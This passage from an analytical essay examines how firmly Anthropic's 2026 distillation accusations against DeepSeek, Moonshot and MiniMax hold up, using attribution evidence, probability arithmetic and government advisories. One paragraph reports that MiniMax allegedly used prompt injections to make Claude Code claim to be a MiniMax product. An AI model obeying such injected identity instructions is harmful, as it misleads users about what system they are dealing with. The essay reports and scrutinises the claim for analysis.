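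If the allegation is true, paying customers rather than MiniMax's staff may have written some of the prompts in its February campaign. MiniMax would still have controlled the accounts and might have trained on the replies. Anthropic has not said when the service opened or whether any of the 13 million exchanges passed through it. If they did, the campaign's focus on agentic coding and its rapid switch to a new Claude model could both reflect customers' choices. Chainalysis found that payments from wallets it suspects are linked to China rise in the days after American companies release new models, although it could not confirm why.

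The trade also makes having Claude's replies weaker evidence that a lab ran the accounts that collected them. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of labs that ran such accounts have a large collection of Claude's replies, compared with 5% of labs that did not. Finding a collection would then multiply the odds that a lab ran accounts by 18. If conversations are easy to buy and 60% of the labs that ran no accounts have a collection, finding one multiplies the odds by only 1.5. A lab may not need to buy anything, since Qian found several public datasets of Claude's reasoning with no clear origin.

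Anthropic's February accusations do not depend on this inference because they started from traffic on its own systems. Evidence from a leaked training set, or from a test that found traces of Claude in a finished MiniMax model, would depend on it. The content of the replies could help separate the two explanations. Bought conversations consist mostly of what resellers' customers asked, so a file of Claude's grades for a lab's own unreleased model would be very hard to explain as a purchase.

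## The evidence tying accounts to three named labs

To name a lab, Anthropic had to identify the customer behind the reseller. Anthropic said it did so with IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure indicators, but it cited different evidence for each lab. Request metadata led it to researchers at DeepSeek and senior staff at Moonshot. For MiniMax, it relied on metadata and infrastructure indicators and checked the timing of the activity against the company's public product roadmap. It did not mention IP addresses in its account of any individual lab, so it is unclear which accusations the addresses support.

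### IP addresses

A provider such as Anthropic can record the IP address each request comes from, and public registries show which organisation holds that address. A request from a lab's own block of addresses would be a direct lead. More often, the address belongs to an internet provider or cloud company with many customers, so an investigator has to compare accounts.

For example, an account under a false name might connect from a hotel in Hangzhou on Monday, an airport on Wednesday and a conference centre on Friday. If an account already linked to a lab's employee connects from the same places on the same days, one person may well be using both. A single shared address would be much weaker evidence, because hundreds of people use the airport's wifi. Even three matches wouldn't be proof, since the accounts could belong to people from different companies who travelled to the same conference.

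Internet providers also reassign IP addresses from time to time and often put many households behind one address. When customers go through a reseller, Anthropic normally sees only the reseller's address, so a match may mean only that two people use the same service. IP evidence is therefore most useful when somebody makes a mistake, such as testing a script from the office before routing it through a reseller. Experienced operators do make such mistakes. In September, Anthropic described a French-speaking hacker who harvested login details on a large scale but exposed the address of a server used in the operation.

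### Request metadata

Request metadata is like a phone bill, which lists the number, time and length of a call but not the conversation. Anthropic did not disclose which fields it used, which is a serious gap because metadata ranges from details shared by millions of people to details that identify a single person.

The number of comparisons matters too. Suppose a clue in the metadata fits one person in 10,000, and an investigator compares 2,000 users of a reseller with the public profiles of 20 senior people at a lab. That makes 40,000 comparisons, so about four should match by chance. Now suppose the investigator starts with only ten users, all of whom sent the same unusual prompts, and three of them match people at the lab. The expected number of chance matches is

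10 × 20 / 10,000 = 0.02,

and the probability of three or more is about one in 750,000. The same kind of match is nearly worthless in the wide search and close to conclusive in the narrow one. Anthropic did not say how widely it searched or how many matches it found.

Metadata can also be wrong. Software often fills in default values, so users of the same program send the same ones, and a careful user can change many of them. Intermediaries may remove or replace others. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Chinese AI companies also use third-party aggregators, which offer many models through one connection and automatically obscure user metadata. Anthropic still reported useful metadata in all three campaigns, so the services the labs used evidently did not hide everything.

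### Infrastructure indicators

Accounts can share servers, networks, software or other technical resources. An operator can open new accounts every day but has more trouble replacing a working server or an app that customers have already installed. An investigator can often follow these resources from one set of accounts to the next, and sometimes to the company that pays for them. Anthropic's September report includes an example from a different investigation, into a network of fake dating apps. Anthropic published the network's web domains, the address of a server that relayed its requests to Claude, the name of a back-end server and the identifiers of two of its apps.

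Each step can fail. An account may lead to a server, the server to a domain and the domain to a company. If each of those three links has an independent 90% chance of being right, the whole chain has a chance of only

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73.

A cloud company may have reassigned a server after a lab used it, or a contractor may have set up a domain for several clients. Shared software is particularly weak evidence because many resellers run the same programs. A server that only one company's employees can use would be much stronger evidence. Anthropic did not say which kind of indicator led it to MiniMax.

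### DeepSeek

Anthropic said it used request metadata to trace the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers at the lab. If that is right, it is strong evidence that the requests did not come from someone outside the lab. Anthropic did not name the researchers or say how many there were, what they were doing, or whether DeepSeek had asked them to do it. AI researchers also have ordinary reasons to use a competitor's model.

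The requests fit poorly with everyday programming. A researcher fixing a script doesn't need Claude to grade answers against a rubric, reconstruct the reasoning behind a completed response or reword questions about party leaders. The shared payment methods and synchronised traffic also suggest an organised project rather than several people's private accounts.

Benchmarking, or testing a model on a standard set of questions, fits the evidence better. Labs routinely compare their models with competitors' models. If DeepSeek had asked three versions of Claude 10,000 questions five times each, it would have sent 150,000 requests, about as many as Anthropic counted. Benchmarking could also explain the rubric grading.

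Benchmarking could account for some of DeepSeek's campaign but probably not for its most distinctive requests. A benchmark doesn't require Claude to invent the reasoning behind an answer that already exists. Benchmarking is also hard to square with the requests to reword sensitive questions, unless DeepSeek was studying how Claude handles censorship. Anthropic gave no breakdown, so these requests could be most of the 150,000 exchanges or a small part of them.

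The researchers could also have been working on their own initiative, or for a university where they held a second post. In that case, DeepSeek would have distilled Claude only if it had trained its models on the replies.

### Moonshot

In Moonshot's case, Anthropic said the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. This sounds looser than tracing an account to a person, although Anthropic may not have intended a distinction. Anthropic did not say whether the match relied on details that many people share, such as a city, or on a rarer combination, such as an employer and job title. If the match is sound, the staff's seniority makes it harder to blame a junior employee acting alone.

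A few senior people probably didn't personally operate hundreds of accounts, so Anthropic presumably linked most of the accounts to Moonshot in some other way. Suppose 10 of 500 accounts matched staff profiles, and investigators added the other 490 because those accounts sent similar prompts through the same reseller. Anthropic could then have strong evidence of Moonshot's involvement but an unreliable estimate of the campaign's size. If a fifth of the added accounts belonged to someone else and all accounts were equally active, Moonshot's total would fall from 3.4 million exchanges to about 2.7 million.

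Ordinary programming is a more plausible alternative explanation here than for DeepSeek. Coding was among the campaign's main targets, and a coding agent can send hundreds of requests a day for a single user. Seventy engineers each sending 500 requests a day would send 3.5 million in 100 days. The NSA, CISA and FBI reported that Chinese AI companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them across teams of developers. The agencies described this as a way to make distillation cheaper, but a company whose programmers preferred Claude would do the same.

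In the later phase of the campaign, Moonshot tried to obtain Claude's reasoning traces. Programming and benchmarking do not normally require these traces, so this is good evidence that Moonshot wanted training data in that phase. Anthropic did not say how many of the 3.4 million exchanges belonged to that phase, and the earlier traffic is more ambiguous.

### MiniMax

Anthropic cited more kinds of evidence for MiniMax than for the other two labs, but it did not mention any individuals. It attributed the campaign to MiniMax through metadata and infrastructure indicators, and then confirmed the timing against the company's public product roadmap. It also said it had detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

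A roadmap match is weak evidence if an investigator uses it to find a suspect. Suppose a lab releases a model every 90 days, and the investigator counts a match whenever a campaign ends in the 30 days before a release. An unrelated campaign would match that lab a third of the time. With six such labs on independent schedules, the probability that at least one matches is

1 − (2/3)⁶ ≈ 0.91.

The match is more useful for checking a lab that other evidence already points to, which is how Anthropic described using it. But in this example an innocent lab would still match a third of the time, so a match at most triples the odds that the lab is responsible.

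Anthropic was watching before the launch, so it could have recorded a prediction of the new model's strengths and approximate release date. A correct prediction would be much less likely to be a coincidence than a match found afterwards. Anthropic has not published one. It also did not name the MiniMax model or give the campaign's dates, so outsiders cannot compare the timing of the campaign and the launch. The NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that MiniMax distilled several American models in late 2025 to improve its M2 model, but it is unclear whether they meant the same campaign.

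MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours, which Anthropic interpreted as an attempt to capture that model's capabilities. A reseller could produce the same effect by making the new model the default for all its customers.

The switch means little unless we know how many ordinary heavy users also move that much traffic in a day. Suppose, hypothetically, that half of all distillers do. If only 5% of ordinary heavy users do, seeing the switch multiplies the odds of distillation by 10. If 40% do, it multiplies them by only 1.25. Anthropic could have calculated the real percentages from its own records but did not publish them. Even if few ordinary users switch this quickly, the switch would be better evidence of the traffic's purpose than of who sent it, because any lab distilling Claude would want the newest version.

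At least some of MiniMax's use of Claude was probably ordinary coding. The NSA, CISA and FBI reported that MiniMax, besides distilling Claude, used Claude Code to generate, analyse and refine code for its own software. Such work could produce even 13 million exchanges, since 200 developers who each sent 650 requests a day would reach that total in 100 days. Anthropic said it followed the campaign from data generation to the model's launch, which suggests that it saw something more specific than coding help, but it did not describe what it saw. Benchmarking is a less likely explanation for most of the traffic, because 13 million exchanges would be enough for nearly 90 tests of the size in the DeepSeek example.

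The agencies also reported that MiniMax used prompt injections (instructions slipped into a model's input to override its normal behaviour) to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product. Programmers rarely care what a coding tool calls itself, but a company would if it wanted training examples in which the model used the MiniMax name, or if it planned to pass off Claude's answers as its own model's. The agencies did not give MiniMax's reason or say how they knew about the injections.

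### Could someone else have sent the requests?

Anthropic might have blamed a lab for traffic from another customer of the same reseller. If two customers shared an account, Anthropic could have told them apart using data recorded with each request, but not using the account's payment card. Anthropic wrote that it traced "these accounts" to DeepSeek's researchers, which leaves open whether it checked every request, as it would have needed to do if customers shared the accounts.

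A lab might instead have hired a data vendor, a company that produces training data for others. The vendor's employees would then have written the prompts and arranged the accounts, perhaps without telling the lab where the data came from. The links to DeepSeek's researchers and Moonshot's senior staff count against this, since a vendor's traffic should lead to the vendor's own people unless the vendor ran software from the lab that still contained the lab's details.

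The public evidence is weaker at ruling out the possibility that a data vendor ran the MiniMax accounts. A vendor would also deliver its data before a model's launch, so the campaign's timing would still match MiniMax's roadmap. The infrastructure indicators might settle the question if they led to servers that MiniMax controlled. If a vendor ran the accounts, MiniMax may still have trained on Claude's replies, but Anthropic would have been wrong about who operated them.

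Deliberate misdirection is the hardest possibility to rule out using public information. Moonshot's staff profiles and MiniMax's roadmap are public, so an impostor could copy details from the profiles or time a campaign to fit the roadmap. Sending millions of requests just to frame a competitor would be expensive, but another lab that already wanted the data could add false clues at almost no extra cost.

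A lab that planted clues to implicate another lab would be taking a strange risk. Anthropic was already looking for Chinese AI companies, so filling traffic with signs of one would do little to help a lab go unnoticed. False clues would make more sense as a precaution, placed where an investigator would find them only after a long search. Metadata that is hard to forge, or a server that only the accused lab could use, would largely rule out such misdirection. Anthropic may have this kind of evidence, but its public description doesn't settle the question.

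### What "high confidence" means

Anthropic attributed all three campaigns "with high confidence", a phrase from intelligence work. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets the US standard for the agencies it oversees in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015), which treats likelihood and confidence as separate things.

Likelihood is the probability that something is true or will happen, and the directive gives a range for each term used to express it. "Likely" means 55–80%, "very likely" 80–95% and "almost certain" 95–99%. Confidence describes the basis for the judgement, including the quality and quantity of the sources, the logic and the analysts' understanding of the subject. Someone who has tossed a coin 10,000 times and got heads about half the time can have high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%, while someone who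 has only glanced at a bent coin might guess the same figure with low confidence. To prevent confusion, the directive bars analysts from combining a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in one sentence.

"High confidence" therefore does not mean 95% or any other percentage, but confidence and probability are still related. According to a study by the National Intelligence University (2024), written in 2019, it is nonsensical for an analyst to call an invasion almost certain, for example, but have low confidence in that judgement, because near-certainty needs a good basis.

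Even within the US government, the phrase has no single meaning. The National Intelligence University found that ICD 203 did not define confidence levels. Most agencies used high, moderate and low, but they disagreed about the criteria. All of them put the most weight on the quality of the sources, while some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the potential for deception. The 2002 intelligence estimate that wrongly described Iraq's weapons programmes also used confidence language without explaining it.

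Anthropic published no scale of its own in February or September. *Threat Intelligence*, the web page of Anthropic's misuse investigation team, says only, in general terms, that the team works out who is responsible "where the evidence allows". ICD 203 does not bind a private company, but it is a reasonable checklist. Under it, analysts should describe their sources and any weaknesses in them, separate facts from assumptions, assess plausible alternatives and identify what would change their judgement. Anthropic named its types of evidence and said that the traffic did not look like legitimate use. It did not discuss whether anyone other than the three labs could have been responsible, or what would change its judgement.

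In *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan, two scholars of cyber conflict, argued that attribution is a gradual reduction of uncertainty, not a puzzle that investigators either solve or fail to solve. Investigators have to explain how an operation worked technically, what it was for, and who was responsible and why, and they may be surer of one answer than another. Anthropic could, for instance, have excellent evidence that DeepSeek researchers sent certain requests but much weaker evidence that the company's management wanted them to.

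### Why two clues may count as one

Several clues should raise confidence only to the extent that they could have gone wrong separately. The figures in the following example are invented.

An investigator thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1:9, that Lab X controls a group of accounts. A commercial database lists the accounts' IP address as belonging to Lab X. The database would give this result for 60% of the groups that Lab X controls and for 3% of other groups, so the listing multiplies the odds by 20, to 20:9, which is a probability of 69%.

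Another AI company then reports that it has also traced the address to Lab X. If the company used a separate method that is just as reliable, the odds rise by another factor of 20 to 400:9, a probability of about 98%. But if it looked up the address in the same database, it would have got the same answer whether or not the listing was correct. With A for the first clue, B for the second and X for Lab X's control of the accounts, the calculation is

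final odds = initial odds × [P(A | X) / P(A | not X)] × [P(B | A and X) / P(B | A and not X)].

When both clues come from the same database, the last fraction is 1/1 and the probability stays at 69%. An investigator who counted the clue twice would think the chance of error was about 2% when it was 31%.

Anthropic's evidence could overlap in the same way. A single connection from a reseller's server can supply an IP address, metadata and an infrastructure indicator. If the investigators misidentify who was using that server, all three clues will be wrong. MiniMax's roadmap is more independent because it came from outside Anthropic's records, but it is one of the weaker clues.

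### The answers from the labs and from Beijing

The three labs were silent at first, as TechInformed also reported, and none appears to have issued a detailed rebuttal since. In July 2026, the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. Moonshot had made no public statement about that accusation either when the technology site Noqta (2026) covered the dispute.

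The Chinese government has responded more often, though only in general terms. TechRadar reported that the Chinese Embassy in Washington denied American accusations of distillation and said Beijing took protecting intellectual property seriously. In the Kimi K3 dispute, embassy spokesperson Liu Chang called the White House's comments "entirely unfounded", according to Noqta.

China's commerce ministry also responded to the Kimi K3 accusation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the ministry's statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*. In its introduction, CSET notes that the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while also arguing that distillation was common in both countries. The second point is true of distillation in general but doesn't address the use of false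 accounts.

The labs' silence is poor evidence of guilt. A company's lawyers might recommend it whether or not the accusation was true, especially while the US government was considering sanctions. The labs would also have struggled to rebut the February evidence in detail. Without knowing which researchers Anthropic meant, DeepSeek could not show that they were somewhere else or had never worked at DeepSeek. But it could have said whether its staff used Claude and for what.

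### Secrecy, motive and privacy

Critics have good reason to complain that outsiders cannot check the evidence. The Chinese blog 野生编辑部 (2026) argued in *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* that even evidence that wouldn't stand up in court can damage a company's ability to raise money once it reaches the US Congress. The blog called the labs' founders politically foolish for ignoring this danger.

Anthropic's best defence for withholding the details is that publishing them would help the labs avoid detection. If a piece of metadata gave DeepSeek's researchers away, they would remove it as soon as they read about it. The companies and authorities that received Anthropic's technical indicators could also compare them with their own records, though some of these recipients are AI labs that compete with the same Chinese companies and so have a stake in the outcome.

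Rid and Buchanan argued that releasing details makes an attribution more credible and lets others correct or improve it. Anthropic released domains and a server address in the dating-app case, but its September section on distillation contains no comparable list for any lab. Anthropic could also have let an independent examiner inspect the records under a confidentiality agreement and publish only a verdict, which would have revealed little to the labs.

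Anthropic's motives are another reason for caution, because it competes with the three labs and has long supported controls on exports of advanced chips to China. In the same post, it wrote that the labs' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and that distillation strengthened the case for the controls. Fox News, the first to obtain the report, opened its story with Washington's efforts to tighten the controls. After the September report, 野生编辑部 wrote that Anthropic had combined breach of contract, fraudulent accounts and the silent forwarding of users' requests under the label "distillation attacks" to persuade American lawmakers to ban training on another model's outputs.

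Anthropic's motive to accuse the labs does not make the accusation false, and the details do not look invented for political effect. DeepSeek was the most famous of the three labs and the obvious target for exaggeration, yet Anthropic attributed by far the fewest exchanges to it. The policy argument deserves more suspicion than the attribution, because even if Anthropic identified every account correctly, the labs may not have owed much of their progress to Claude. That depends on how much Claude's replies improved their models, and Anthropic published no measurement of this effect.

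The investigation also raises a privacy problem, because Anthropic used records of people's requests to identify users whose names resellers had hidden. The same methods could identify a journalist or dissident in China who uses a reseller because Anthropic does not sell Claude there. Fraud investigators do have to identify the people behind false accounts, and Anthropic published no names. Withholding them is broadly consistent with ODNI's directive ICD 203, which allows analysts to include personal information only when it serves a specific analytic purpose.

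Leaving out the researchers' names protects them from public attention, but Anthropic could still have matched an account to the wrong person. It shared its indicators with the authorities and has not said whether these included anyone's identity. Someone it mistook for a DeepSeek researcher might never find out, and would have no obvious way to correct the error.

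## Corroboration from other companies, the US government and later cases

Most of the evidence Anthropic cited in February came from its own records. The main exception was its statement that industry partners had in some cases seen the same actors and behaviour on their own platforms. Anthropic did not name the partners or say which of the three campaigns they had seen.

It matters which campaigns the partners saw because they differed so much in size. Moonshot and MiniMax accounted for about 99% of the 16 million exchanges, so if the partners saw only DeepSeek's campaign, their evidence bears on about 1% of the total.

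### When a second observer adds weight

Suppose Anthropic sends a cloud company a list of 40 IP addresses labelled "Moonshot". The cloud company searches its logs, finds heavy traffic from 30 of them and replies that it has seen Moonshot too. The reply confirms that those 30 addresses are busy, and perhaps that their traffic looks like distillation, but it adds no evidence that Moonshot is behind them, because the cloud company got the name from Anthropic.

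The cloud company could provide much stronger evidence by starting from records that Anthropic lacks. It bills its own customers, so it may have an invoice, a company registration or notes from a sales call. If those records had led it to Moonshot before Anthropic mentioned the lab, an error in Anthropic's metadata could not explain why the two companies agreed.

Many real cases probably fall in between, with a partner that has its own logs but already knows which answer Anthropic expects. Its analysts may then read ambiguous records as confirmation. Anthropic could avoid this by sending three unlabelled sets of addresses and asking which of ten Chinese labs was behind each. A partner guessing at random would have a 1 in 1,000 chance (10 × 10 × 10) of getting all three right.

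Anthropic has not said how its partners reached their conclusions. It was already sharing its technical indicators in February, so any recipient that has since accused the same labs may be at least partly repeating Anthropic's findings.

### OpenAI named DeepSeek, Google named nobody

OpenAI accused DeepSeek 11 days before Anthropic did. In a 12 February 2026 memo to the House Select Committee on China, it said it had observed accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees" developing ways around its access restrictions. The accounts reached OpenAI's models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from, according to the Reuters story in The News International. Taipei Times (2026), which carried Bloomberg's story on the memo, reported that OpenAI had based this on an internal review of accounts.

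OpenAI also wrote that it knew DeepSeek employees had developed code to collect the outputs of American models for distillation. It is not obvious how OpenAI could know this, since a provider's logs record the requests a program sends but not the program's code. DeepSeek's engineers may have pasted the code into ChatGPT for help, or OpenAI may have had another source.

Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) said that OpenAI and Anthropic together had accused Chinese firms, including all three labs. However, the passages reporters quoted from OpenAI's memo name only DeepSeek. Elsewhere the memo refers to "Chinese actors", including in a passage Computer Weekly quoted about how their methods had changed.

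OpenAI's suspicions went back more than a year. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI say they blocked suspicious accounts possibly linked to Deepseek* described accounts the two companies had blocked in autumn 2024. OpenAI declined to give Fortune (2025) details of its evidence.

OpenAI's memo is the best public corroboration of Anthropic's case against DeepSeek, because OpenAI has its own accounts and logs and reached its view of DeepSeek long before Anthropic published anything. But the two companies both belong to the Frontier Model Forum and could have shared findings privately before February. OpenAI also competes with DeepSeek, and it published no more of its records than Anthropic did. If the memo is right, DeepSeek's staff were distilling American models through intermediaries. That makes it more plausible that they did the same to Claude but doesn't establish it.

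On the same day as OpenAI's memo, Google Threat Intelligence Group published *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini. The campaign was not much smaller than the one Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. Google inferred from the breadth of the questions that somebody wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English. Labs in China, Korea or France could all have that goal, so it does not show that a Chinese lab was responsible.

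Google did not attribute the campaign to any lab or country. It said that attempts to copy its models came from private companies and researchers around the world. Its report is good evidence that large distillation campaigns happen, but it is not evidence of who was behind the accounts at Anthropic.

Some later accounts missed this distinction. In written testimony for the House committee's April hearing, Mahmood wrongly listed Google among the companies that had accused Chinese firms, citing the Google report. Just Security combined the disclosures of three American developers into one pattern and used it to explain China's apparent gains in efficiency. The think tank CNAS (2026) was more careful and credited only Anthropic and OpenAI with documenting the activity of named Chinese entities.

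### What the US agencies said about each lab

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory: DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The table shows what the agencies alleged about the three labs that Anthropic had accused in February.

| Lab | Period | American models | Alleged purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Since at least late 2024 | 12 listed versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok | Training R1 and V3, including for legal tasks, writing, answering questions and agentic work |
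| Moonshot | Since at least mid-2025 | 18 listed versions from the same four families | Training Kimi K2 on GPT-4o data and Kimi K3 on Claude Fable 5 data; software engineering and maths |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Several versions of Claude and Gemini | Improving M2, especially its reasoning and software engineering |

The agencies stated all this as fact, with no confidence levels. The only footnote in the passages on these three labs cites DeepSeek's own technical report, for a $5.6 million training cost that the agencies called misleading. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*, the agencies sorted the companies' tactics using MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The catalogue helps security staff recognise a campaign, but readers can't learn from it how the agencies knew who ran this one.

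They were more cautious about Beijing's role, writing that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. On the ICD 203 scale, "likely" would mean a probability of 55–80%. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* pointed out that being aware of the campaigns is also a weaker charge than directing them.

The agencies may have had sources of their own that they did not publish, since the NSA intercepts foreign communications and rarely explains how it learned something. Parts of the advisory appear to come from somewhere other than Anthropic's publications. The legal and writing tasks that the agencies listed for DeepSeek are absent from Anthropic's February account. The agencies also accused StepFun, which Anthropic did not name in February or September, of distilling four Claude models. Anthropic's September report covers Xiaomi and SenseTime, which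 are not among the six companies in the advisory.

The list of models that Moonshot allegedly distilled includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download and run on their own computers. OpenAI would normally have no record of Moonshot using it, so the agencies may have seen records from Moonshot itself or from an intermediary. The model's presence on a list of malicious distillation is also odd, because Moonshot needed no fraudulent account to use it.

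Other parts of the advisory look much more like Anthropic's own findings. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies said Moonshot's targets included agentic reasoning, coding and data analysis, and computer vision. Anthropic had used almost the same words in February. The agencies also described a method of extracting a model's reasoning that Anthropic had already reported. If those parts came from the indicators Anthropic gave the authorities, they are not independent evidence.

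### Checking the advisory's dates

The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled the 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Public release dates show this cannot be entirely right.

| Month | American models on the agencies' list | DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | | V3 (26th) |
| January 2025 | | R1 (20th) |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 (24th) | |
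| March 2025 | | V3 update (24th) |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 (22nd) | R1 update (28th) |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 (9th) | |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 (5th), GPT-5 (7th) | V3.1 (21st) |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (29th) | V3.1 update (22nd), V3.2 experimental version (29th) |
| December 2025 | | V3.2 (1st) |

DeepSeek released the original V3 and R1 before any of the four Claude models on the list existed, so it cannot have used those Claude models to train the R1 that made it famous in January 2025. At least eight of the 12 American models on the list came out after R1. The clearest exceptions are GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so for the original R1, the advisory fits OpenAI's complaint better than Anthropic's.

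The agencies may have meant later versions. The R1 update of May 2025 could have been trained on outputs from Claude 3.7. V3.1 came out only two weeks after GPT-5, which left little time to collect GPT-5's outputs and train on them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the hardest to reconcile with this explanation because Anthropic released it on the same day as DeepSeek's experimental V3.2. The first model in either family that could realistically have been trained on Sonnet 4.5's outputs was the final V3.2 in December.

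The MiniMax entry also suggests that the agencies use one name for a whole series of models. They said that MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve M2, but Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, three weeks after MiniMax released M2. MiniMax released an updated model, M2.1, in December. Using one name for a series could explain why Sonnet 4.5 is on DeepSeek's list, but the dates would still be wrong, because 29 September is too late to count as mid-2025. Either the period should run to late 2025 or some of the models do not belong on the list.

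The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. The figure comes from the technical report on the original V3, so any distilled data behind that model must have come from older models such as GPT-4o, not from the Claude models on the list.

In a smaller error, Moonshot's list of 18 entries includes the same Google image model twice, once under its official name and once under its nickname, Nano Banana.

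A more important discrepancy concerns Claude Fable 5. The agencies wrote that Moonshot had extracted significant data from it to train Kimi K3, as the White House had alleged. Two days later, Anthropic wrote that only one of its distillation cases involved Fable. It did not say which, but its account of Moonshot mentions only Opus, a different Claude model. It wrote that Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, had tried to distil Fable, then given up and switched to other models. If that was the one case, Anthropic had published nothing to support the government's best-known accusation about Claude. The agencies may have had records that Anthropic lacked, or they may have been wrong.

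These problems weaken the advisory's details more than its identifications of the labs. An official who merges several reports can easily attach the wrong dates to a list, and that mistake doesn't make it more likely that another company sent the requests. But the dates and model names are among the few things outsiders can check, and several of them fail that check, so the claims outsiders can't check deserve less trust. The advisory still adds some weight to the claim that all three labs distilled American models, but it is poor evidence about which Claude model was used to train which Chinese one.

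### Anthropic's later findings on Moonshot and DeepSeek

Anthropic published new findings on 10 September. It attributed more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot, or about 250,000 a day. At that rate, Moonshot would have needed two weeks to match the total Anthropic reported for it in February. Anthropic also attributed 12.1 million exchanges over 14 days in July to DeepSeek, or about 860,000 a day. At that rate, the DeepSeek campaign reported in February would have taken a little over four hours.

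EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* noted that Anthropic's figures for different labs cover different periods. DeepSeek's 14 days may have been unusually busy, so comparing its daily rate with Moonshot's three-month average is not fair.

If the September findings are right, they make the February accusations more plausible, but only to a limited extent, because distilling Claude seems to have become common. Anthropic attributed campaigns to seven Chinese labs in September. The more common the practice became, the less can be inferred about a lab's past from its later conduct. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose that 90% of the labs that distilled Claude before February were still doing it in the summer, and that 45% of the other labs had started by then. Catching a lab in the summer would then only double the odds that it had been distilling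 Claude before February.

Anthropic also made both the February and July attributions, perhaps using the same clues. If it wrongly linked a server to Moonshot in February and kept that link in its records, it would have attributed the server's traffic to Moonshot again in July.

Anthropic's claim that Moonshot and DeepSeek relayed their own users' requests to Claude is more useful here because it rests on a different kind of evidence. The people who wrote those requests thought they were using Kimi or a DeepSeek model. An engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company gave Kimi internal code and working login credentials. Another user, who Anthropic thought was likely affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance footage of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. One DeepSeek user was an IT operator working with data from a Russian government agency associated with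 the defence ministry.

Such a request could reach Claude only if somebody who handled the lab's customer traffic passed it on. That could have been the lab itself, but many people buy access to Chinese models through resellers, and a reseller could have sold "Kimi" and supplied Claude. Zhang and colleagues found resellers that delivered a different model from the one they sold. However, resellers usually swap models to save money, and Claude normally costs more than Kimi. A reseller with stolen Claude credentials might not care about the price, but it would be unlikely to relay 300,000 requests in ten days.

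Anthropic's account of DeepSeek is harder to explain as the work of a dishonest reseller. Anthropic said that DeepSeek checked incoming requests for text showing that a customer was using an outside coding tool, such as Claude Code, and then relayed the requests of some of those customers to Claude Opus. This describes DeepSeek's own software, so if it is accurate, Anthropic had information about DeepSeek's internal systems that it did not claim to have in February. It did not explain how it got this information.

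Relaying a request becomes distillation only when the lab saves the exchange and trains on it, as Anthropic said both labs did. A lab that only shows Claude's answer to a customer is reselling Claude under its own name, perhaps because its own model is overloaded or not good enough. Anthropic said Moonshot saved at least some of the relayed exchanges. The ten-day sample averages almost 30,000 relayed requests a day, or about 12% of Moonshot's average daily traffic over the three months. If Anthropic counted relayed requests in the total and that sample was typical, most of the 23 million exchanges were not relayed requests.

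MiniMax had by far the most traffic in February, but the claims about it have the least corroboration. The quoted parts of OpenAI's memo don't name it, and Google named no companies. Anthropic's September report gives no new count of MiniMax's exchanges, only the allegation about a proxy service run through a shell company. The only other corroboration is the advisory, which has unreliable details, and whatever Anthropic's unnamed partners saw.

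### Denials and outside checks

Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg on the relaying claim, and DeepSeek did not reply to a request sent outside office hours, according to *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026). The Next Web reported that none of the six companies in the advisory responded to requests for comment on it. The Chinese government again rejected the American accusations in general terms.

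The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, citing people with knowledge of the matter, reported that China's internet regulator was nevertheless investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had sent sensitive user data to Claude. Officials visited both companies' offices and questioned executives and staff to judge how serious the leak was, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik, which summarised Western press reports.

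The investigation doesn't confirm the claim, because the regulator would have had reason to look into it even if it doubted it. The inquiry is also narrower than Anthropic's accusations. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) noted that Alibaba was not its focus, although Anthropic had attributed a much larger campaign to that company. This is probably because Anthropic accused Alibaba of distilling Claude but not of sending customers' data to Claude. Chinese officials can therefore deny the distillation and still investigate whether labs sent customers' data to Claude. Unlike Anthropic's American partners, they can inspect the labs' servers and compel the labs' staff to answer questions.

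Independent researchers could also have tested the relaying claim with Anthropic's help. Suppose a researcher made up 2,000 random phrases, sent half of them to Kimi in separate requests and gave Anthropic the full list. Anthropic would then search its records and say which phrases had arrived. If Moonshot relayed 1% of requests at random, about ten of the 1,000 phrases would turn up, and the probability that none would is

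0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004.

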